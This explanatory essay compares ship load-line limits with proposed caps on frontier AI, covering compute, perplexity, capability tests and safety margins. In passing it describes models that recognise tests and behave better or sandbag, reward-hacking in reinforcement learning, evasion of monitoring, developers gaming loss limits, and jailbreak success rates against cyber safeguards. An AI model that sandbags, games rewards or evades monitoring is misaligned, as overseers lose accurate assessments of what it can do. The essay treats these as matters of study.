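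These rates probably miss some poor surveys. In the Tokyo region in 2025, officers detained ships certified by the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai 311 times and held the society responsible in 39 of those cases. Many of the other ships may have deteriorated after a sound survey, but an officer who finds a corroded ventilator can't always tell what state it was in at the last survey.

Publishing the results helps governments and owners avoid the worst societies, but it hasn't solved the problem. The Paris MoU reported that societies were responsible for more detainable deficiencies than in previous years, and that there was "a measurable decline in the quality" of some societies. The Tokyo group has discussed certificates that were extended for longer than the treaties allow. A port officer can easily check the Load Line Convention's five-month limit on extensions, since the dates are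 on the certificate.

### Ships under false flags

A ship under a false flag claims to belong to a country that has not registered it. No government has guaranteed its survey, so its load line certificate may be worthless even if the marks on the ship's side look correct.

The IMO announced in May 2025 that Sint Maarten, in the Caribbean, had no international ship registry. Yet officers in the Tokyo region inspected ships claiming its flag 32 times that year, up from seven in 2024 and none in 2023. Only four of the 32 inspections led to a detention. Some may have preceded the announcement, when officers had less reason to doubt the ships' papers. In October the Tokyo group agreed to adopt measures against fraudulent registration.

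Flag rankings are useless against ships that falsely claim a flag, because there is no registry to put under pressure. Tokyo MOU notes that inspections of ships claiming Sint Maarten's flag are no longer relevant to judging flag performance, although the flag still appears in its low-performance list. A port officer who recognises the fraud can act against the ship, because the limits in Article 21 protect only ships with a valid certificate.

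Port officers never get to inspect many of these ships. Tankers in the "shadow fleet", which carries oil in breach of sanctions, may pass along a country's coast without entering its ports. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* quotes the heads of the Paris MoU, who acknowledged that port state control has "inherent limitations" against such ships and called for new strategies and closer international cooperation. A year later, the Paris MoU was still warning that ships outside its inspection system endangered crews, other ships and the sea.

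Governments can intercept such a ship at sea. The law of the sea allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. In December 2025 the United States seized the tanker Skipper near Venezuela, and Guyana's maritime authority said the ship had been flying Guyana's flag without being registered there. But the United States was enforcing oil sanctions, not safety rules. Boarding a tanker at sea takes a warship or helicopters and can cause a diplomatic dispute, so governments are unlikely to do it often just to check how a ship is loaded.

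## What could be measured on an AI system to set a limit?

Draught is an unusually good quantity to limit because an inspector can check it from the quay and it is hard to fake. An owner could repaint the mark in the wrong place, but the certificate records where it belongs, and the only way to make a ship float higher in the same water is to take weight off it. Known mechanics also relates draught to the danger. On the 150-metre ship in the earlier calculation, every extra centimetre of draught removes 28 cubic metres of reserve buoyancy, whatever the cargo.

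The main candidates for an AI limit are the amount of computation that goes into training, perplexity, and scores on capability tests.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, that comes to:

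6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model falls just short, and another two trillion tokens would take it over. A developer may exceed this threshold but must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the serious risks it poses and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold or change the threshold.

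A government can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, because the developer has to reserve chips and electricity in advance. But laboratories usually keep the total compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. He said that most of the models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

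That figure matters because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. McCandlish said this threshold had already left one serious incident outside regulation, the one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

On the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5, took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that training methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, and a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ would allow it even though the same limit would have blocked Fable 5.

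Even steady progress quickly makes a fixed compute threshold outdated. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will have an equally capable successor that takes 10²⁵ in about three years and four months. A regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but it will then also cover more harmless models whose developers use older methods.

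The Royal Commission of the 1870s warned of a similar problem with ships, since a lighter hull can carry more cargo at the same draught. The problem is limited for ships, because two similar hulls at the same draught have the same reserve buoyancy however much of the weight is cargo. With AI, a better method produces extra capability, which is what the limit is supposed to restrain.

### Perplexity

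Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose a model gives the four tokens that actually come next in a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplied together, these make 0.01. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse, because there are four tokens:

(1 / 0.01)^(1/4) = 3.16

On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same four tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a perplexity of 1.87. Developers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.63 for the second.

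On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity for shared limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. If that is right, measuring how well a model predicts gets close to the source of its abilities. Perplexity also lacks the low ceiling of an ordinary test, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

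Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a dataset of the company's internal source code, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to the mathematical model reduced the number of equally likely choices from about 2.7 to 2.1.

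Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

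Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin. Their limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Similarly, under the load line rules, an owner who can show that a ship survives flooding may load it deeper. The treaty gives the freeboard for each category in millimetres, but Altman and Brockman named no number. They said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

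Perplexity is precise, but two laboratories' scores cannot be compared the way two ships' draughts can, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2. The second model has the worse score per token but predicts the passage better, because its total loss is 240 rather than 250.

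A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters and giving every developer the same text. Each laboratory currently uses its own text. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased one, while OpenAI's run from 0.99 to 0.732. The gap between the two companies' figures doesn't show that either is ahead.

The choice of text can also distort comparisons between one company's models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has suggested that OpenAI's scores may have improved partly because newer models train on more code. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact, but notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI admits its test dataset is small.

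Loss is much less closely linked to danger than draught is. A naval architect can calculate how much reserve buoyancy a ship will have at a draught it has never reached. OpenAI could match losses to abilities only after building the models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Anthropic's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

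The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns through rewards to solve problems and write code. The table shows the cases Kaplan gives, with figures from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can place models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests.

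| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A model that predicts text very well is almost certainly capable, but one that predicts less well may have gained a great deal from later training. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which weakens comparisons between the two companies' models but does not affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3, both made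 by OpenAI.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game a limit on loss. A developer under a perplexity limit would want the loss to look worse than it is, just as a shipowner wants the draught to look smaller than it is. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but may be as capable as any other.

A milder version would be enough. Suppose a developer trains a model to give one easy token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, which adds about 0.14 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would score 0.90, almost the same as GPT-4, but could still do the same mathematics.

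An auditor would probably notice that trick. Kaplan lists subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second objective, or using test text in a slightly unfamiliar format. A developer could also end up with a worse pretraining loss without intending to cheat, because nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss and a worse one hardly affects sales. A developer can get a worse score on a capability index only by selling a weaker product or lying about it.

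The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, misbehaviour scores fell as the underlying model grew, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

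This evidence is thin because the sample is four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was under observation. Stronger pretraining also has dangers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models doing the monitoring will also improve. Neither company has shown which risk is greater. The ship rules dealt with a similar worry, that a limit on draught would encourage weak hulls, by adding separate strength requirements.

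### How much would a perplexity limit slow progress?

Even if developers could not lower their models' perplexity any further, post-training would still improve the models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly this happens, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and the largest has a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the underlying models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than anything in their training data, and adjusted for differences in how the models divide text into tokens.

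Ivanov then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date. In this fit, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0) at fixed perplexity, that is, without models predicting text any better. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year overall during the period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

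On these figures, a perplexity limit would at best roughly halve the speed of progress, so that models under the limit would take about three years to gain 20 points on the index instead of a year and a half. The limit would become looser every year, unlike a load line, which stays equally strict for as long as the ship keeps its shape.

Ivanov is not sure how well the result applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT. The estimate also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a binding limit, they would move money and researchers to post-training, and capability at fixed perplexity could rise faster than it did before. The result was much the same for code, web pages and other text, which weakens Ord's objection to measuring on code. Restricting the data to one laboratory changed the estimate more, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

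OpenAI's record also suggests that the relationship between loss and capability is unstable. Its models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR puts the later rate at about four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how one draws the trend.

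Capability indices show no matching acceleration. A METR research note suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason through a problem, and that using them better can raise test scores while loss barely changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that METR offers this only as a possible explanation. The opposite mismatch occurred earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best capability score nearly doubled from April 2024, at a time when OpenAI's loss was almost flat and laboratories were turning to reinforcement learning.

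### Capability tests

Capability tests measure the danger most directly because they examine what a model can do. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Unlike training compute or perplexity, the difference between the two groups' success rates gives an estimate of how much the model would help a real attacker.

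A test result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full capability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, and the high-elicitation forecasts assume better prompts, tools and supporting software. The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time looks weak in a test that allows one attempt, but someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a correct answer will succeed 88% of the time. Testers have a few weeks with a model before release, while users may have years and can copy each other's methods.

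A ship floats at the same depth whether or not an inspector is watching, but some AI models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave more carefully than they would elsewhere or deliberately do badly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) warned that it had become more common for models to recognise tests, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In Fable 5.2's audit, the best-behaved of the four models was also the one most aware of the test, which makes its score hard to interpret.

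Tests also become less useful as models improve. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. It also reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Once every leading model scores near that ceiling, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and a limit that depends on it stops working.

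METR tries to avoid this by measuring how long a task would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. Few were long enough to challenge it, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for those. The same relative uncertainty in a ship's draught of 9.4 metres would give a range of about 4 to 52 metres, for a hull 12 metres deep.

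By November, METR's researchers were reporting that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They had added longer and more open-ended tasks, which are harder to score because a computer can check whether a program runs but not whether a research idea is good. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Staff can make such judgements for a handful of models, but the work is slow and two judges may disagree.

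Test scores can also overstate ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test, but a limit is meant to prevent the worst uses, and someone planning a cyberattack can pick the tasks that models do best.

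### Which combination comes closest to draught?

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. It can follow the loss during pretraining, and it can test capabilities properly only once post-training has finished. A sensible rule would use compute to decide which projects need supervision, loss as an early warning, and capability tests for the limit itself. The developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first.

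Among the models in Kaplan's table, limits at a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 140 would allow GPT-4o. The loss limit would stop GPT-4.5, and the capability limit would stop o1 and o3, which a loss limit alone would miss. A laboratory that used heavy reinforcement learning to avoid the loss limit would run into the capability limit.

Kaplan's own proposal is similar. It keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved. The last two are more like the conditions of assignment than like draught, because they concern the protections that make a given level of capability tolerable.

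The combination still lacks a common scale. Laboratories would need to run the same tests and measure loss on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text secret so that it did not end up in training data. Outsiders also could not check the result for themselves, as they can a ship's draught. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit independent evaluators with access like that of employees, but the public would still have to trust the evaluators' findings.

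The hardest feature of a load line to reproduce for AI is the assurance that an inspector gets from seeing the mark above water, which shows that the ship is within its limit. A very low loss or a high test score is good evidence that a model is capable, but a poor result is weak evidence that it isn't. The model could do better with further training or better prompts, or it could have performed below its ability on the test. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to leave a margin for capability that the tests did not find.

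## How large must a safety margin be when the use of an AI system is unknown?

Whoever limits AI capability has to decide how far below the danger threshold to set the limit. European rules require developers to leave a margin, and the leading developers have described buffers or early warnings, but mostly in words rather than numbers. AI developers have nothing comparable to the table a surveyor uses to work out a ship's freeboard to the millimetre.

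### The margin in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it defines tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Before releasing the model, the developer compares it with the tiers and allows for a safety margin.

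The margin must allow for three uncertainties. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, since testers may not have brought out the model's full capability and similar assessments have been inaccurate before. Someone may also bypass or disable the safeguards. Only the second uncertainty has a close counterpart in the freeboard calculation, which assumes that the ship stays as it was surveyed and that its hatches remain shut.

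The Code requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but does not specify its size. The developer must explain its margin in a report to the AI Office, the European body that supervises these models, and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. A sample framework for the Code from METR (2025) likewise calls for "appropriate safety margins". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk to accept but must fix their criteria in advance, so they cannot relax them when a release is near.

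A margin can also be measured in time. Developers that sign the Code estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to recall models, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

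Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how much risk they will accept and use that decision to help set capability thresholds. They advised companies to then rely mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advised leaving a margin for errors in estimating and reducing risk. They also recommended aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since good data may not arrive in time.

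### Buffers in the developers' own frameworks

Because a model could improve between two rounds of testing, Google DeepMind planned early-warning tests in its first safety framework, in 2024, that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" before the model reached a dangerous level, which the company calls a Critical Capability Level. In the 2025 version, it gave those tests an "alert threshold". Google DeepMind (2025) explained in a later update that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

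The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, adds a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new levels an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed buffer. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Otherwise, the company had to strengthen its safeguards first. The first version also committed the company to pause if it could not do so in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

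The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. It argues that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. Loading a ship lightly protects its crew whatever other shipowners do, but one AI company's safety margin does little to protect the public from another company's model.

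Under one of its thresholds, Anthropic would treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was plausibly doubling the rate of progress. If the baseline is a ninefold effective increase in scale each year, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold increase a year. Anthropic counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which provides some lead time. It also suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, which would set a limit below the danger threshold.

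OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each area of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For AI that improves AI, the framework describes High as an earlier milestone, by which OpenAI must have made significant progress on the protections that Critical will require. The distance between the two levels therefore works as a margin, although OpenAI defines it by what models can do rather than by a score.

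In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved work into more secure environments. Monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. The framework's two levels gave the company a reason to slow down, but it was still building some of the safeguards when the model arrived.

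*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined tolerance, nobody can work out a safety margin, because there is no definite danger threshold to measure it from. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also predate the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks.

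### The margin as a sum

The uncertainties in the Code suggest a way to calculate a margin. A model stays short of the danger threshold until the next check if:

measured capability + test error + gains after release + growth before the next check < danger threshold

The last three terms on the left make up the margin. Test error is capability the model already has but the test missed. Gains after release come from better prompts, added tools or further training of the same model. Growth before the next check is the improvement in the developer's newer models, some of which may be in use inside the company before anyone has fully assessed them.

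All the terms must be on the same scale, such as points on a capability index. The sum also treats the danger threshold as fixed, though better defences in the outside world can raise it.

Tests can underestimate a model's ability. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes the Code's requirement that developers use testing methods that match the abilities of likely misusers. Some developers count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would pass this test 41% of the time, but a user who made 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, under OpenAI's framework testers can find a way to overcome the behaviour, or the company can use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

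Tests of an AI system's capability can have very large errors. METR's upper bound for the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could do was 5.5 times its best estimate, a difference of about two and a half doublings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that a similar measure for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. The two measures cover different tasks and use different success rates, but if METR's measure doubled at the same pace, a margin that covered only this test error would have to equal nearly a year of progress.

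The evidence on gains after release is thinner. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI's tests of two versions of an Anthropic model, both called Claude Mythos Preview, on a simulated company network. The earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. If the versions had been equally capable, the later one would have had at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. But the later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, so its abilities had apparently grown.

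Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months three months later. If a regulator had used the first figure to set a margin for six months of growth, the margin would have allowed for three quarters of a doubling. At the faster rate, models would have used it up in about three and a half months. Newer models then surpassed even the faster projection.

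Until there is evidence that the errors are independent, it is safer to add them in full. Three independent terms, each uncertain by 4 points, would have a combined uncertainty of √(4² + 4² + 4²), or 6.9 points, instead of 12. But the terms probably rise together, because a new training method can speed up the next model, improve the current one through an update and produce abilities that the old tests were not designed to find.

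### A worked example

Suppose the frontier gains 20 points a year on a capability index, and models under a perplexity cap agreed by developers improve 52% as fast, which is Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models. The capped models then gain 10.4 points a year, so a 10-point margin that has to cover only growth lasts about a year. Ivanov's interval runs from 35% to 75%, and the margin would last 17 months at the low end and 8 months at the high end.

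We now assume 4 points for test error and 3 for gains after release. The last column of the table shows the margin needed if a developer must reassess its models every six months.

| Speed compared with the frontier | Points gained per year | Time for growth to use up 10 points | Margin for a six-month check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.0 | 17 months | 10.5 points |
| 52% | 10.4 | 11.5 months | 12.2 points |
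| 75% | 15.0 | 8 months | 14.5 points |
| 100% (no cap) | 20.0 | 6 months | 17.0 points |

Test error and later gains use up 7 points of a 10-point margin. The remaining 3 points allow for about three and a half months of growth at the middle rate. A regulator that wanted checks every six months would need a margin of about 12 points. If the danger threshold were at 170, the limit would be 158.

All these numbers except Ivanov's percentages are assumptions, and nobody has established what score on an index is dangerous. Still, the example shows that an AI margin shrinks between checks, whereas a ship's freeboard is the same on the last voyage of the year as on the first if the crew maintains the ship. The size of an AI margin therefore means little unless the rule also sets how often someone must check it.

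At 20 points a year, a 12-point margin holds back a little over seven months of frontier progress, which might include better medical advice or software that finds security flaws before criminals do. Developers could reduce the margin by producing better evidence. Cutting the test error from 4 points to 2 would raise the limit by 2 points, or about five weeks of progress. Checking every three months instead of six would raise it by another 2.6 points at the middle rate.

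### Can a margin allow for uses that nobody has recorded?

The Convention's zones are based on wind records, and a critic can object that an AI margin has no such basis. There are no records of how people will use a new model, their habits change as they learn what it can do, and some look for ways to cause harm. The calculation in the previous example would then use invented numbers, so its result would look more precise than it is.

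Records from older models are of limited help in predicting how people will use a new one. If a model cannot break into a well-defended network, its users' logs contain no successful break-ins, however many people have tried. The absence of successful break-ins therefore does not indicate whether people will use its successor to carry them out.

Results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, show how fast this can change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while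 GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The test conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models could defeat a real organisation with an alert security team, but it shows that models can go from never succeeding at a task to succeeding nearly every time within one generation.

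Part of the jump may occur because an attack in such tests succeeds only if every step does. AISI's easier network takes 32 steps. If the steps are independent, a model that completes each one 90% of the time would finish the whole attack in about 3% of runs, and a model that completes each one 99% of the time would finish it in 72%. A test that records only complete attacks would therefore show almost no success and then a sudden rise, much as the risk to the Derbyshire's hatch cover stayed near zero until the bow had sunk by about a metre.

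Finer measures show a large but less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compared the same two models at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A regulator that tracked these scores, or the success rate at each step, would get more warning than one that waited for the first complete attack. It could also use them to measure a safety margin, which it could not do with a test that every model fails.

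Adversaries are a harder problem than novelty because, unlike a storm at sea, an attacker tries one method after another and can share whatever works. When OpenAI tested Astra with disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 26. These figures are only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts, but they show that a failure rate averaged over all requests badly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

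A margin in capability still gives some protection against adversaries. An attacker who gets past every safeguard is limited to what the model can do, so the attack achieves little if the model is well short of the danger threshold. This is a reason to measure the margin with safeguards switched off, as AISI did. The regulator then doesn't have to predict how an attacker will get past them.

The margin does not protect against a danger that nobody has thought to test for. A model could be 12 points below the threshold for cyberattacks and already past the threshold for some harm that has no test. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The Code tries to fill this gap with open-ended testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of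 learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Such reports could eventually do for AI what wreck returns did for shipping, but they come only after the harm has happened.

### Early load lines also rested on thin evidence

The first regulators of ships knew less than the objection implies. Wind records determined where and when the winter mark applies, but the amount of extra freeboard required in winter seems to come from an old rule of thumb, and the early freeboard tables were based largely on judgement.

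Those limits were still useful because even a rough one could stop gross overloading while officials argued over the last few inches. Similarly, experts who disagree by 10 points about the danger threshold for AI may still agree that a model 30 points above the highest estimate needs stronger safeguards. This supports setting an imperfect limit early and revising it.

But revision has to keep up with the technology. After the judge reported on the Derbyshire in November 2000, governments took about two years and seven months to agree on stronger hatch covers. In the worked example, models under a perplexity cap would gain 27 points in that time, more than twice the margin.

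Shipping regulators could also learn from disasters because the deaths in each wreck were limited to one ship. AI regulators may not have the same chance. Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would prevent regulators from learning through a series of smaller accidents. For such risks, a regulator should start with a larger margin and reduce it as evidence comes in. For smaller and more frequent harms, such as mistakes in office work, the historical method of setting a limit, counting the failures and adjusting the limit is reasonable.

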